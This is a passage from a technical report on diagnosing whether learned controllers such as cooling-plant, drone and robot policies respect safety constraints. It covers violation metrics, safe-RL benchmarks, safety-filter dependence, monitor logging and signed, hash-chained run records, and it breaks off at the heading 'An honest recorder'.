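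With stronger assumptions, a monitor can always output true or false instead of "unknown". *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) describes such a monitor, which also reports a confidence level. It assumes that the system moves among finitely many states with fixed but unknown probabilities. It bases the verdict on the set of probabilities that makes the observed trace most likely, and the confidence on a comparison of likelihoods. The monitor also needs a lower bound on the smallest probability. That bound has to come from outside the log, which is a serious problem if the failure that matters happens once in ten years.

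### What an average conceals

If a building's owner allows the cooling plant to exceed its temperature limit for an average of 1 minute a day over a year, the plant still complies when all 365 minutes fall on one day and the building is too hot for about six hours.

Researchers distinguish soft violation, where good episodes offset bad ones, from hard violation, where they do not. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, define both for a series of K episodes. If Cₖ is the expected cost in episode k and d is the limit, their definitions amount to:

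soft violation = max(0, Σ(Cₖ − d))

hard violation = Σ max(0, Cₖ − d)

The table applies these formulas to measured minutes, with one day as an episode and d = 1.

| Overheating over 365 days | Average per day | Soft violation | Hard violation | Worst day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute every day | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 minutes every fifth day | 1 | 0 | 292 | 5 |
| 365 minutes on one day | 1 | 0 | 364 | 365 |

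The average and the soft violation are the same in all three rows. The hard violation separates the first row from the others, but it is not much higher for six hours of heat than for 73 brief excursions. A supervisor who cares about long episodes also needs the value for the worst day.

Measured and expected costs can give very different hard violations. Suppose a policy has a one-in-five chance each day of overheating the plant for 5 minutes. Its expected cost is exactly 1 minute a day, so its hard violation is zero under Zhou and colleagues' definition. But its log would look much like the second row, with a measured hard violation of around 292 minutes. Anyone who reports a hard violation should state whether it uses measured or expected costs.

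Guarantees about training often cover only soft violation, which lets episodes below the limit offset episodes above it. According to *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), earlier algorithms that train with a multiplier could be fully unsafe in half of their episodes and still meet their guarantee. With the algorithm in that paper, the share of episodes that exceed a limit by any fixed amount shrinks towards zero as training continues. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) sets a stricter standard that requires the expected cost to stay within the limit in every episode.

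*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) points out that offsetting can also happen within an episode. If the cost is the temperature minus a limit of 26 degrees, the costs of one hour at 30 degrees and four hours at 25 add up to zero. Counting only the degrees above the limit gives 4 degree-hours. To constrain every step, engineers can use a 0-or-1 cost like the one Tabas and colleagues propose and set the allowance to zero. No step then has a negative cost that could cancel a violation.

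### Four kinds of margin

Suppose the limit is 26 degrees and the room is at 24 degrees, warming by 0.2 degrees a minute. It briefly reached 25.5 degrees in the past hour. Four common definitions of the margin give four different values.

| Margin | Calculation | Value now | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instantaneous distance | Limit minus temperature | 2 degrees | A sensor |
| Robustness score for "below the limit throughout the past hour" | Smallest distance during the hour | 0.5 degrees | A trace and a formally stated limit |
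| Predicted time to violation | Distance divided by rate of warming | 10 minutes | A forecast |
| Barrier value with a 10-minute allowance | Distance minus 10 times the rate of warming | 0 degrees | A model of how the plant responds |

The instantaneous distance is the easiest to check, but it does not show the direction or speed of change. Two degrees may be plenty while the room is cooling but too little while it is warming quickly. Any sensor error also affects the distance. If the sensor reads 0.5 degrees too low, a true margin of 1.5 degrees appears as 2.

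The robustness score comes from signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on measurements over time. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) sets out the scoring rules. A comparison such as "temperature below 26" scores 26 minus the temperature. "And" and "always" take the lowest of the scores they combine, while "or" and "eventually" take the highest. The trace satisfies the requirement if the score is positive and violates it if the score is negative.

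Such scores can describe behaviour that a simple distance cannot. Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, use a more expressive language to require that a signal settle after a disturbance. The signal must enter a band of 0.5 either side of some level within 10 time units, then stay there for 8 units. In one example, the signal ranges from 1.75 to 3.0 even in the calmest 8-unit window, which is 0.625 either side of the middle, so the score is 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125. A monitor may need up to 18 time units of data to compute this score.

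The final score of an unfinished trace is uncertain, so *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) computes an interval that covers the score under every possible continuation. Because this interval can only narrow, it can hide later changes. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a vehicle that must stay below a speed of 10 for 100 time units. The vehicle breaks the limit at time 20, and by time 30 the upper end of the interval has fallen to −5. It stays at −5 when the vehicle slows down and when a new violation begins at time 40. Zhang and colleagues' alternative also measures how far the current moment is from contributing to a violation, so it can show an improvement or a new violation.

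Scores are also hard to interpret when a rule combines different units. If a rule says "temperature below 26 or pressure above 300", its score is the larger of two margins, one in degrees and the other in pressure units. Chalupa and colleagues warn that this score has no direct physical meaning, and suggest dividing each quantity by its known operating range. The choice of range matters. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives an example in which the vehicle-speed part of a rule can score at most 50 and the engine-speed part at most 2,100. A score of 45 is nearly the best possible for vehicle speed, but dividing it by 2,100 gives about 0.02, which makes it look as if the rule was barely met.

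The predicted time to violation is in minutes, so an operator can compare it with the time needed to act. But it is sensitive to errors in the estimated rate. Suppose the software calculates the rate from two readings taken five minutes apart, each with an error of up to 0.2 degrees. A true rate of 0.2 degrees a minute could appear as anything from 0.12 to 0.28. With 2 degrees left before the limit, the prediction would range from about 7 to 17 minutes. A straight-line forecast also fails when the weather, the load or the controller's own actions change.

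A barrier function assigns each state of the process a number, h, that is zero or more when the state is safe. Engineers often use it in a safety filter, which allows only actions that satisfy ḣ + αh ≥ 0, where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is a positive constant. h can then fall no faster than α times its current value, so if it starts positive it never drops below zero. If h is the number of degrees between a room's temperature and its upper limit, and α = 0.1 per minute, the filter lets the room warm by at most 0.2 degrees a minute when 2 degrees remain, and by at most 0.1 when 1 degree remains.

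*ParallelCBF* (Ma, Yang and Lu, 2026) uses two barriers to keep a drone away from an obstacle. One is the squared distance to the obstacle minus the square of a safety radius. The other is the distance minus both the radius and a speed-dependent allowance for braking and motor delay. Suppose the drone is 2 metres away, the radius is 1 metre and the allowance at its current speed is 1.5 metres. The squared barrier is 3, but the speed-dependent one is −0.5. An operator who saw only the 3 might think the drone had 3 metres to spare, and would not know that it was already too close to stop comfortably. Both values also depend on the model, since the protection fails if the drone brakes more slowly than the engineers assumed.

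### How early an alarm must sound

An alarm at the limit comes too late for an operator to prevent the violation. If the temperature rises by 0.2 degrees a minute and the operator needs 10 minutes to respond, the alarm must sound at least 0.2 × 10 = 2 degrees below the limit. For a limit of 26 degrees, the highest safe threshold is 24 degrees.

The 10 minutes must include everything between crossing the threshold and the moment when the temperature stops rising. If the software reads the sensor every five minutes, the temperature may cross the threshold just after a reading and rise another degree before the next one. If the cooling takes a further five minutes to have an effect, that adds one more degree. The alarm would then have to sound 4 degrees early, plus an allowance for sensor error. The calculation should also use the fastest plausible warming rate for the plant. At 0.4 degrees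 a minute, the 4 degrees would become 8.

A fixed threshold that is early enough for a fast rise will also trigger unnecessary alarms during slow, harmless ones. Engineers can instead trigger the alarm when the predicted time to violation falls below the response time. For a rise of 0.02 degrees a minute, this alarm would sound only 0.2 degrees before the limit. Its reliability depends on the forecast, so a fixed threshold close to the limit is still a sensible backup.

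Learned controllers make this harder because training often rewards them for running close to a limit. If the most efficient policy keeps the room at 25.5 degrees, an alarm at 24 would sound all day. The owner would have to train the policy against a lower limit, which uses a little more energy, or rely on an automatic response that needs less time than a person.

### How much a clean record proves

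Suppose the log shows 300 days without a violation. If the days are independent and each has the same probability p of a violation, the probability of seeing none in 300 days is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1% this is 4.9%, so the daily rate is at most about 1% with 95% confidence. For n days without a violation, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a bound close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 95% confidence level means that the method gives too low a bound at most 5% of the time.

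The upper bound on the violation rate shrinks slowly as days without a violation accumulate. To show that violations happen on fewer than one day in 10,000, the operator would need about 30,000 days without one, or 82 years.

A clean record also gives no information about how long a violation would last. If overheating could last all 1,440 minutes of a day, a violation rate of 1% would mean an average of up to about 14 minutes a day. 300 clean days would then be too few to show that the plant meets a limit of 1 minute a day on average, which would take nearly 12 years of clean days. But if a reliable backup chiller limits overheating to 60 minutes a day, 300 clean days are enough, because the bound on the average falls to about 0.6 minutes.

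This calculation assumes that somebody chose the 300 days in advance. If a reviewer instead checks the log every day for ten years and reports the first run of 300 clean days, a controller that breaks its limit on 1% of days has about an 86% chance of producing such a run. The reviewer's 1% bound would then have far less than 95% confidence.

*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two guarantees that address this problem. A pointwise guarantee means that the interval at any one chosen time contains the true value with, say, 95% probability. A uniform guarantee means that, with 95% probability, the intervals at all times contain it. Statisticians call a series of intervals with the uniform guarantee a confidence sequence, so a reviewer can check a confidence sequence as often as they like and stop at any time.

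A simple way to build a confidence sequence is to divide the 5% chance of error among the checks. If the reviewer looks every 30 days, the k-th check can use 0.05/(k(k + 1)), and these shares never add up to more than 5%. The tenth check, after 300 clean days, gets about 0.045%, and the bound on the daily rate rises from 1% to about 2.5%. Henzinger and colleagues get tight intervals with more refined methods, but their uniform intervals are still wider than their pointwise ones. In their examples from bank lending and college admissions, the monitors processed each observation in less than a millisecond, so speed is unlikely to be a problem for a cooling plant that takes a reading every few minutes.

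Days are rarely independent, because heat waves last for several days. Suppose the weather comes in ten-day spells, and either every day in a spell has a violation or none does. The 300 days then contain only 30 independent observations, and the bound rises to about 10%. Henzinger and colleagues handle dependence by assuming that the system has settled into a stable pattern and that there is a known limit on how long its starting state affects its behavior. When the monitor can observe the system's full state, they need fewer assumptions and get more accurate estimates.

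Drift is worse, because no statistical correction can make up for conditions missing from the log. A log from September to June covers about 300 days but no July or August. Changes to the controller cause the same problem. Luo and colleagues retrained their cooling controller every day, so 300 clean days under such a schedule would come from 300 versions. The rule of three would then bound their average rate, but the latest version could be much worse than the average. Its one clean day only bounds its rate below 95%, which is almost no information.

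### What the log should contain

The log should keep the raw, timestamped measurements as well as any averages or scores. An investigator can later use the temperature readings to calculate the hard violation, the worst day or the longest continuous excursion, none of which can be recovered from a yearly average. A supervisor can also compare past forecasts with the raw readings to check whether the predicted margins can be trusted.

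Each entry should include the limit in force at the time. If the owner lowered the limit from 26 to 25 degrees in June, a recorded margin of 0.5 degrees could mean a room at 25.5 or at 24.5. Entries should include alarm thresholds, look-ahead periods and the allowances inside a barrier function for the same reason. Ma and colleagues' software writes the thresholds for a training run to a file before the run starts and computes the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. Operators could save and hash the limits of a running plant in the same way.

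An estimate also needs its uncertainty and assumptions stated. "No violations, so the daily rate is below 1%" omits most of what a regulator needs. A better entry would give the dates and number of days, the versions that ran, the confidence level and whether the bound allows for repeated checks. It would also explain how the calculation treats dependence between days and list any conditions the controller has not yet run in, such as a summer heat wave.

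## Benchmark tests of constraint diagnostics

In a simulator, researchers can measure a policy's true constraint cost and compare it with the limit used in training. They can also train the same policy many times and switch off its safety filter, which few plant owners would allow.

### Training against a limit

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,480 training runs on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks. In four navigation tasks, a small robot moves around a flat surface and is penalized for touching forbidden areas or objects. In four velocity tasks, a jointed robot runs forward as fast as it can under a speed limit.

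For each task, they first trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. From the curve of cost against multiplier, they picked the multiplier that should just meet each of two limits. They then compared this fixed multiplier with the ordinary update rule and the PID rule. They ran every setting ten times, for a total of 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs. The reported costs are averages over the last 5% of training.

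The average cost over the ten runs exceeded the limit in 18 of the 48 combinations of three methods, eight tasks and two limits. Seven of the 18 used the fixed multiplier, four the ordinary rule and seven the PID rule. Half were less than 10% over the limit, and some of those excesses may be due to chance. The largest relative excess was on the PointGoal navigation task, where the PID rule averaged 27.47 against a limit of 10. Spoor and colleagues tested only one setting of the PID rule, with gains of 0.0001. At that setting, an excess of 17 adds only about 0.0017 to the multiplier's running-sum term at each update, so a better-tuned version might have done well.

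| Task and limit | Fixed multiplier | Ordinary rule | PID rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal, 25 | 25.48 ± 1.82 | 25.52 ± 0.56 | 30.84 ± 1.98 |
| PointCircle, 25 | 4.75 ± 3.93 | 19.94 ± 7.73 | 23.37 ± 6.63 |
| PointButton, 25 | 14.11 ± 4.93 | 26.73 ± 2.30 | 24.85 ± 8.39 |
| HalfCheetah, 400 | 283.79 ± 427.59 | 315.36 ± 190.69 | 386.97 ± 62.40 |

The table gives the average cost and the standard deviation across runs. On PointGoal, all three methods averaged above the limit of 25, so switching between them would not have brought the average cost within the limit. No method was reliably best elsewhere. Among the results that met the limit, Spoor and colleagues marked the ordinary rule as best in seven cases, the PID rule in six and the fixed multiplier in two.

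On PointCircle, the multiplier chosen for a limit of 25 produced an average cost of 4.75. A reviewer who knew only the multiplier and its intended limit would have expected a cost about five times as high. The extra caution sacrificed little reward in this case. The average reward was 45.16, compared with 46.10 for the PID rule at a cost of 23.37.

Spoor and colleagues also plotted reward against cost, so that the slope estimates the shadow price. On PointButton the slope was nearly constant. On the Hopper velocity task it was steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to 300 and then steep again. A concave curve cannot steepen again, so the Hopper curve probably reflects the limits of training as well as those of the task. A shadow price estimated from such runs would also reflect both.

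### One trained policy at a time

The ten runs in each setting differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the random choices made during training. On PointButton, the PID rule's average cost of 24.85 met the limit of 25, and Spoor and colleagues marked it as the best result for that task and limit. But the standard deviation was 8.39, so if the ten policies' costs were spread evenly around the average, about half of the policies would have broken the limit.

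On HalfCheetah, the fixed multiplier's average cost was 284, well below the limit of 400, but at least one run must have exceeded the limit. The standard deviation was 428, whereas ten costs between 0 and 400 with that average could have a standard deviation of at most about 190. On the Walker2d velocity task, the fixed multiplier averaged 410 against a limit of 400, but the spread was so large that some runs must have complied.

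Spoor and colleagues ask whether developers should train against a stricter limit than the one they must meet. For 95% of the PointButton policies to stay below a cost of 25, their average cost would have to be about 11, assuming a normal distribution with the same spread. This would be hard to achieve, because when they trained with the PID rule and a limit of 10, the average cost was still 15.56, and the average reward fell from 5.41 to 3.83.

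A reviewer has to approve one trained policy, identified by its weights, based on its own tests. If engineers retrain with the same code and limit but a different seed, the old results do not apply to the new policy. If they train ten policies and submit the one with the lowest measured cost, they need to test it again, because the lowest of ten measurements is partly due to luck.

### Budgets met overall and broken in one scenario

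A test of a single policy can still mislead if it reports only an overall average. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) trained policies to plan air strikes in a wargame simulator. Each policy reads a description of the mission and chooses one of 8,640 plans, some of which amount to standing down. A mission counts as a violation if a crewed aircraft is lost, returns with less than 15% of its fuel, or enters closed airspace. The budget allowed violations in 5% of missions.

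The benchmark covered seven training methods with three seeds each. Each of the 21 policies trained on 8,000 missions and was then tested on 200 new missions in each of five scenarios. The table shows four of the policies. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) is designed to enforce the budget at every training update. The masked Lagrangian method uses a multiplier and also blocks strike routes that would cross closed airspace.

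| Policy | Salt Pan | Basin Ridge | Narrow Sea | North Fell | Long Reach | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, seed 0 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.4% |
| Masked Lagrangian, seed 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1.1% |
| Masked Lagrangian, seed 1 | 0 | 39 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.9% |
| Masked Lagrangian, seed 2 | 0 | 153 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15.3% |

The CPO policy met the budget overall but violated a limit in 17% of its Salt Pan missions. The masked Lagrangian policy with seed 1 also met the budget overall but violated a limit in 19.5% of its Basin Ridge missions. Neither policy broke the rule it was trained on, because training limited only the average over scenarios. Someone about to fly in Basin Ridge would need the figure for that scenario.

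The same weights can also pass or fail a test depending on how the software chooses a plan. A policy gives each plan a probability, and the software can either take the most probable plan or draw one at random according to those probabilities. For the Lagrangian method without the mask, taking the most probable plan led to 12 violations in 3,000 test missions, while random draws led to 174. Anyone reporting a test result should therefore state which option the software used.

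A low violation count can also mean that the controller did nothing. In Basin Ridge and Narrow Sea, there were effective plans that produced no violations in 200 tests, but the five constrained methods that learned anything held back from attacking in 23 of 30 cases. Bagci and colleagues point out that a violation record cannot show whether the learner failed to find a safe plan or no safe plan exists. Two other policies attacked in every Narrow Sea mission and broke no limits, but destroyed no targets. A cooling controller that returned control to the written rules every hot afternoon could have an equally clean record. The log should therefore show how often the controller did not act and what it achieved when it did.

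Bagci and colleagues' own method came closest to meeting the limit in every test. It trains a separate model to predict the risk of each plan, blocks plans above a threshold and adjusts that threshold using the last quarter of the training missions. Its three policies had at most six violations in any set of 200 test missions, whether the software took the most probable plan or drew one at random. They still held back in about a quarter of the missions or slightly more.

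### Policies that depend on their filter

If a safety filter blocks risky actions, a clean record does not show whether the policy itself is safe. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 policies to balance a pendulum or dock a simulated spacecraft. They trained some with a filter and some without, and tested them with the filter on and off. These are the average success rates for one training algorithm and one type of filter:

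| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that policies sometimes come to depend on the filter, and that the random seed partly determines which ones do. Penalising each intervention during training made dependence less likely but still possible. The policies that scored 92% with the filter on fell furthest when it was off, so a high success rate with the filter on does not rule out dependence.

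*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which three simulated robots crossed a space containing four obstacles. The safety filter prevented every collision during training. Without it, the policies from a standard training algorithm collided in 98.3% of episodes, although every robot still reached its goal.

One reason is that the filter turns many different proposals into the same action. Suppose a cooling plant's filter keeps the chilled-water setting at 6 degrees or above. Proposals of 2, 4 and 5 degrees all become 6, so training provides no evidence that 2 is worse than 5. The filter also keeps the process away from dangerous states, so the policy never learns how to get out of them.

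Gadipudi and colleagues reduced the policy's dependence on the filter by training on the executed actions instead of the proposed ones. This alone cut the collision rate without the filter to 8%. They also computed the filter's output for thousands of invented near-collisions and trained the policy to imitate it. With both changes, the policies had no collisions in the three-robot test and collided in 7% of episodes with 16 robots.

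A policy's dependence on its filter may be acceptable if the filter always stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with an ideal filter does not reduce the policy's eventual performance, provided the same filter runs in operation. An ideal filter prevents every violation and restricts the policy no more than necessary. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) likewise says that using the same filter in training and operation is critical, because the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections.

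These results are a good reason to approve the policy and its filter as one unit, but a weaker reason to skip the test with the filter off. A real filter can fail, or a technician can disable it, and the supervisor needs to know whether the policy would then perform slightly worse or break its limits almost immediately.

Task success is a poor measure of whether a controller respects its constraints. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) reports that robot policies succeeded about 80% of the time with or without a safety filter. Without the filter, they spent 56% of the time in an unsafe state and committed at least one violation in every run.

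### A monitor that logged only its approvals

*The Unexpired Plan* (Zhao and Scherer, 2026) studied diffusion policies, which generate a short sequence of robot actions by repeatedly refining random noise. The refinement takes a lot of computing, so accelerators reuse parts of earlier calculations. A monitor called a gate compares a stored quantity with a new one and allows reuse if they are similar enough. Zhao and Scherer tested 114 accelerator settings on four families of policies and measured whether the simulated robots still completed their tasks.

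One accelerator cut the success rate on a set of ten tasks from 97% to 6%. Its gate had logged 161,000 reuses, and all of them passed its check, but the gate recorded a value only when it accepted a reuse, so the log could never show a failing value. When Zhao and Scherer recorded the value on every call, the gate accepted only 53.8% of calls.

Even a complete log would not have solved the problem, because the gate relied on similarity, which was the wrong measure. On one task, the harmful accelerator had a similarity of 0.843, above its threshold of 0.80, yet the robot failed all 150 attempts. A better measure was how much the accelerated actions differed from the original policy's actions. This difference was 0.502 for the harmful accelerator and 0.014 for a harmless one.

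Results also depend on how the system responds to a warning. Zhao and Scherer gave one gate the exact error of every accelerated action. When the gate allowed acceleration again after each rejection, success still fell by about 21 points because small errors accumulated. When the first rejection switched acceleration off for the rest of the episode, success fell by about 1 point, but the robot used acceleration for only 2% of the episode. A log therefore needs to record what the system did after each warning.

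Zhao and Scherer's own monitor compares the accelerated actions with the unused part of the original policy's last full plan. That part is available without extra computation because the policy plans further ahead than the robot acts before the next calculation. For the accelerator that had lost 91 points, the monitor reduced the loss to 0.3 points but left almost no gain in speed. The comparison cannot detect an accelerator that repeats the old plan, because its actions then match the plan perfectly, however outdated the plan is. Zhao and Scherer therefore added a second check for such repetition.

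On three of the four policy families, running the original policy at regular intervals kept the selected accelerator's loss below 1 point without the monitor. The strongest evidence for the monitor comes from a fifth family, tested after the design was fixed. On that family, the loss was 6.7 points with these regular runs alone and 0.2 points with the monitor added.

### What to log at each step

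At every control step, the log should record the action the policy proposed, the action the equipment executed and any intervention between them. If one policy proposes a chilled-water setting of 6 degrees and another proposes 2, the filter makes the plant run at 6 in both cases, so a log of only the executed settings would make the two policies look equally safe.

The log also has to include the steps on which the filter or monitor checked an action and left it alone. Without them, nobody can calculate how often it intervened, which is the same gap as in the gate's log. A separate entry should show whether the filter was running, since an absence of interventions could otherwise mean that someone had switched it off.

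The log should record the cause and size of each intervention as well as the number of interventions. Hamilton and colleagues compared filters that make the smallest possible correction with filters that switch to a backup controller only at the last moment. One switch could matter more than a hundred small corrections, so raw counts from different filters are not comparable. An operator or the equipment's own controls could also cause an intervention, and the log should distinguish these from the safety filter.

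Recording both proposed and executed settings takes little storage in a slow process. A cooling controller that chooses 12 settings every five minutes would produce 6,912 numbers a day. Software can also collect most of this record automatically. The filter interface in Ma and colleagues' drone software receives the proposed action and returns the corrected action, a diagnostic flag and the barrier values. They have tested it only in a simple two-dimensional simulation.

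With such a log, a supervisor can see that the filter is intervening more often even while violations stay at zero. In one pendulum experiment in *Learning When to Act* (2026), the filter intervened on 80.6% of steps. The experiment was therefore a poor test of the learned policy, since the filter determined most of the behaviour. A low intervention rate is less informative. It may only mean that the process has not yet met difficult conditions, so it cannot replace a simulated test with the filter off.

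### From simulators to real plants

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) provides nine simulated planning and control problems, including generator scheduling and compressor maintenance, because robot tasks differ from industrial plants in many ways. It tests five constrained training algorithms and uses a conventional optimisation program to calculate the highest reward possible without breaking any constraints. On the compressor problem, that maximum was −1,222. One algorithm achieved −1,188, which it could do only by breaking constraints. Its measured constraint violation was 752, compared with 20 to 30 for three of the others.

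The same algorithm's cost at the end of training also differed substantially from its cost in a separate evaluation. Spoor and colleagues' figures come from the end of training, so their policies might have had different costs in a separate evaluation. On a production-scheduling problem, none of Ramanujam and colleagues' algorithms brought the cost below 71, even though the optimisation program had found a schedule that met every constraint.

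Some of these simulators also correct impossible actions before executing them. The production simulator, for example, cancels a batch if the equipment it needs is busy. Real equipment might instead reject the command or start the batch late. A policy could depend on the simulator's corrections just as it can on a safety filter, so developers should log these corrections as interventions too.

Simulators usually give the policy and filter better information than a plant would. Hamilton and colleagues' policies received the complete and exact state of the process. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) reports that a filter made robot policies safer in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. But that filter used an exact simulator to predict the effect of each action. A cooling plant's filter would have to use an approximate model and sensors that drift.

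The failure rates in these benchmarks do not apply to real plants. Spoor and colleagues' figure of 18 out of 48 depends on their choice of tasks, limits and training time, so it gives little indication of how many cooling controllers would break their limits. A failure in simulation can still prove that a training method does not guarantee compliance, but a success is weaker evidence because the simulator contains only the faults and weather that its designers included.

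Gadipudi and colleagues tested their policies on real drones without a filter, and every drone reached its goal without contact in 17 of 18 flights. The drones flew at a fixed height, and a motion-capture system supplied their positions. Even if the flights were independent and equally difficult, one failure in 18 would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 24%, at 95% confidence.

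## Versioned run records and what they prove

The drone flights that Gadipudi and colleagues reported are evidence about the policy weights used in them, and a retrained policy would need its own evidence. Each test result, operating log and approval therefore needs a link to an exact version. A run record links a trace to the artifact bundle that produced it.

### What goes into the bundle

A manifest is a short file that lists everything in the artifact bundle. Each item lets a supervisor answer a question that may come up months later.

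| Item | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Which policy chose this action, and what would it choose for other readings? |
| Code commit (a saved state of the source code) | How did the software turn readings into inputs and outputs into commands? |
| Dependencies (outside software libraries) | Did a library update change the controller's behaviour? |
| Configuration | Did the software take the most probable action or draw one at random? |
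| Seeds | Can anyone repeat the random choices made in training and testing? |
| Simulator and data versions | Had the policy met a heat wave before its approval? |
| Constraint definitions, units and limits | Did 3 minutes above 26 degrees break the rule in force that day? |
| Safety-filter settings | Should the filter have changed this action? |
| Multiplier history | Had training settled when the engineers took the policy from it? |
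| Evaluation results | What evidence did the approver have? |
| Approver and date | Who allowed this version to run, and did they do so before it started? |

A name alone often does not identify the exact code or data that a run used. *FSPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller that adjusts the settings of language-model training as it runs. An engineer can edit the code after the last commit and run the edited copy, so Hu and colleagues record the commit together with a flag for uncommitted edits. They also keep the resolved configuration, meaning the values the run used after the software filled in the defaults. Data folders have the same problem, because someone can add readings to "summer data" without renaming it. Ma and colleagues put a hash of their 31,415 training episodes in the manifest of their software release, so anyone with a copy can check that it is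 the same dataset.

For the invented cooling plant, a manifest could look like this, with each hash cut to four characters:

```
version        cooling policy, 14 July 2026
weights        policy.bin        hash 7c1f
code           commit 9b2e, no unsaved edits
dependencies   packages.lock     hash e04a
configuration  run.yaml          hash 51d8
seeds          training 11; evaluation 500 to 799
simulator      plant model 3.2   hash 2ab6
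data           1 April to 13 July 2026, hash d97c
constraint     minutes above 26 °C
limit          30 minutes in each 30-day period
filter         chilled-water setting at least 6 °C
multipliers    lambda.csv        hash 06fe
               (energy units per minute; last value 2)
evaluation     results.csv       hash b385
               (300 simulated days, 0 minutes above 26 °C)
approved       J. Ortiz, 14 July 2026, 09:20
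```

A reviewer can see from this manifest that the training data ran from April to mid-July, so the policy had no data from August. The manifest also shows that the evidence for approval came from simulated days.

### How hashes tie files and log entries together

Binding a trace to a version takes four steps:

1. Software computes a hash of each file. With SHA-256, the usual method, the result has 64 characters whatever the size of the file.
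2. The software writes these hashes into the manifest and then hashes the manifest itself. The result identifies the version, because a change to any file changes that file's hash, and so changes the manifest and its hash too.
3. When the controller starts, its software hashes the files it has loaded, compares them with the manifest, and writes the manifest's hash at the top of the trace.
4. An investigator who later receives the bundle and the trace repeats the calculation and checks that the hashes match.

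The third step must use the files that the controller loaded. If the software copied the identifier from a settings page instead, a technician could replace the weights without updating the page, and the log could show the wrong version for months.

The hash should also leave out anything that has no effect on the controller. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) at first included an annotation that did not affect training, so two identical training runs could get different hashes. Liu fixed this by hashing only the step number, the computed change and the weights before and after it. Engineers at the cooling plant could likewise keep their comments in a separate file.

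A trace keeps growing, so it needs a different arrangement. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁ ∥ entryₜ),

where H is the hash function and ∥ joins two pieces of text. A toy version shows how this works. Multiply the previous hash by 7, add the new temperature reading and keep the last two digits. Starting from 1, the readings 24, 27 and 25 give 31, 44 and 33. If someone deletes the 27, the chain becomes 31 and 42. If they swap the last two readings, it becomes 31, 42 and 21. In both cases the final value no longer matches the recorded 33.

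The toy version is easy to cheat because replacing the last two readings with a single 16 also gives 33. Nobody knows a practical way to find a replacement that leaves a SHA-256 hash unchanged.

Liu tested the chain by changing one number in the first entry of a copied 100,000-decision trace, and the checking software rejected the copy at the first step. This was an easy case, because Liu left the later hashes as they were. Someone who controls the whole file can change an entry and recompute every hash after it, which makes the chain valid again. They can also cut entries off the end. In the toy example, 31 and 44 are a valid chain for a log with two readings. Detecting either change requires someone else to hold a copy of a later hash.

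### Signatures and outside timestamps

A digital signature prevents anyone without the signer's private key from replacing the manifest and recomputing its hashes unnoticed. The signer creates the signature with that key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. This is useful when a plant buys its controller from a vendor. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) gives a similar reason for signing large AI models: the team that trains a model is generally not the team that uses it.

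The foundation's format, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, suits an artifact bundle well. It lists the hash of every file, including weights, configuration and datasets, and puts one signature over the whole list. The signature sits in a separate file, so the model's files stay unchanged. In June 2025 the format did not yet support custom fields, and the foundation was still working with the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) to add details such as data sources and hardware. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), which the coalition approved that September, is about building towards tamper-proof records of this kind. A plant can write its limits, test results and approval in an ordinary file and include that file in the signed list, without waiting for custom fields.

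A valid signature shows only that someone with the key signed the list. Maruseac and colleagues' format accepts company certificates, self-signed certificates and bare keys, so the person checking the signature needs another way to know whose key it is. Sigstore, a signing service, ties signatures to an identity such as an account. The example command for checking a model in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires the user to enter the expected identity and the provider that vouches for it.

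An outside timestamp addresses the problem of recomputed chains. According to the documentation of *model-signing 1.1.1*, signing through Sigstore adds an entry to an append-only log outside the signer's files, and the verification software checks for proof that the entry is there. The cooling plant could similarly send the latest hash from its trace to an outside service every midnight. An operator who wanted to rewrite the 14 July entries on 20 July would then have to change the outside copy too. The operator could still change entries made since the last midnight without doing so.

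A timestamp can prove that an approval existed before the new version started, but not that the engineers submitted all their test results. They might have run ten tests and timestamped only the best one.

### An honest recorder

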